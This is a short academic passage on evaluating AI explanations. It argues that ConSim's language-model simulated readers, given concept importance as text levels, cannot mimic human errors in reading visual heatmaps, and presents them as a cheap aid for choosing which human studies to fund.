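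Even a language model that used the explanations perfectly would not show how people read a visual display. *ConSim* (2025) sorts each concept's importance into four levels and states the level in a text prompt, so the model never has to judge a colour or add up the brightness of a heatmap. The model therefore cannot reproduce the mistake of the readers in Schuff and colleagues' study, who judged longer highlighted words to be more important. A vision model could look at the heatmap, but it might make different mistakes from people. *ConSim* presents its simulated readers as a cheap approximation that can help researchers decide which human studies are worth paying for.
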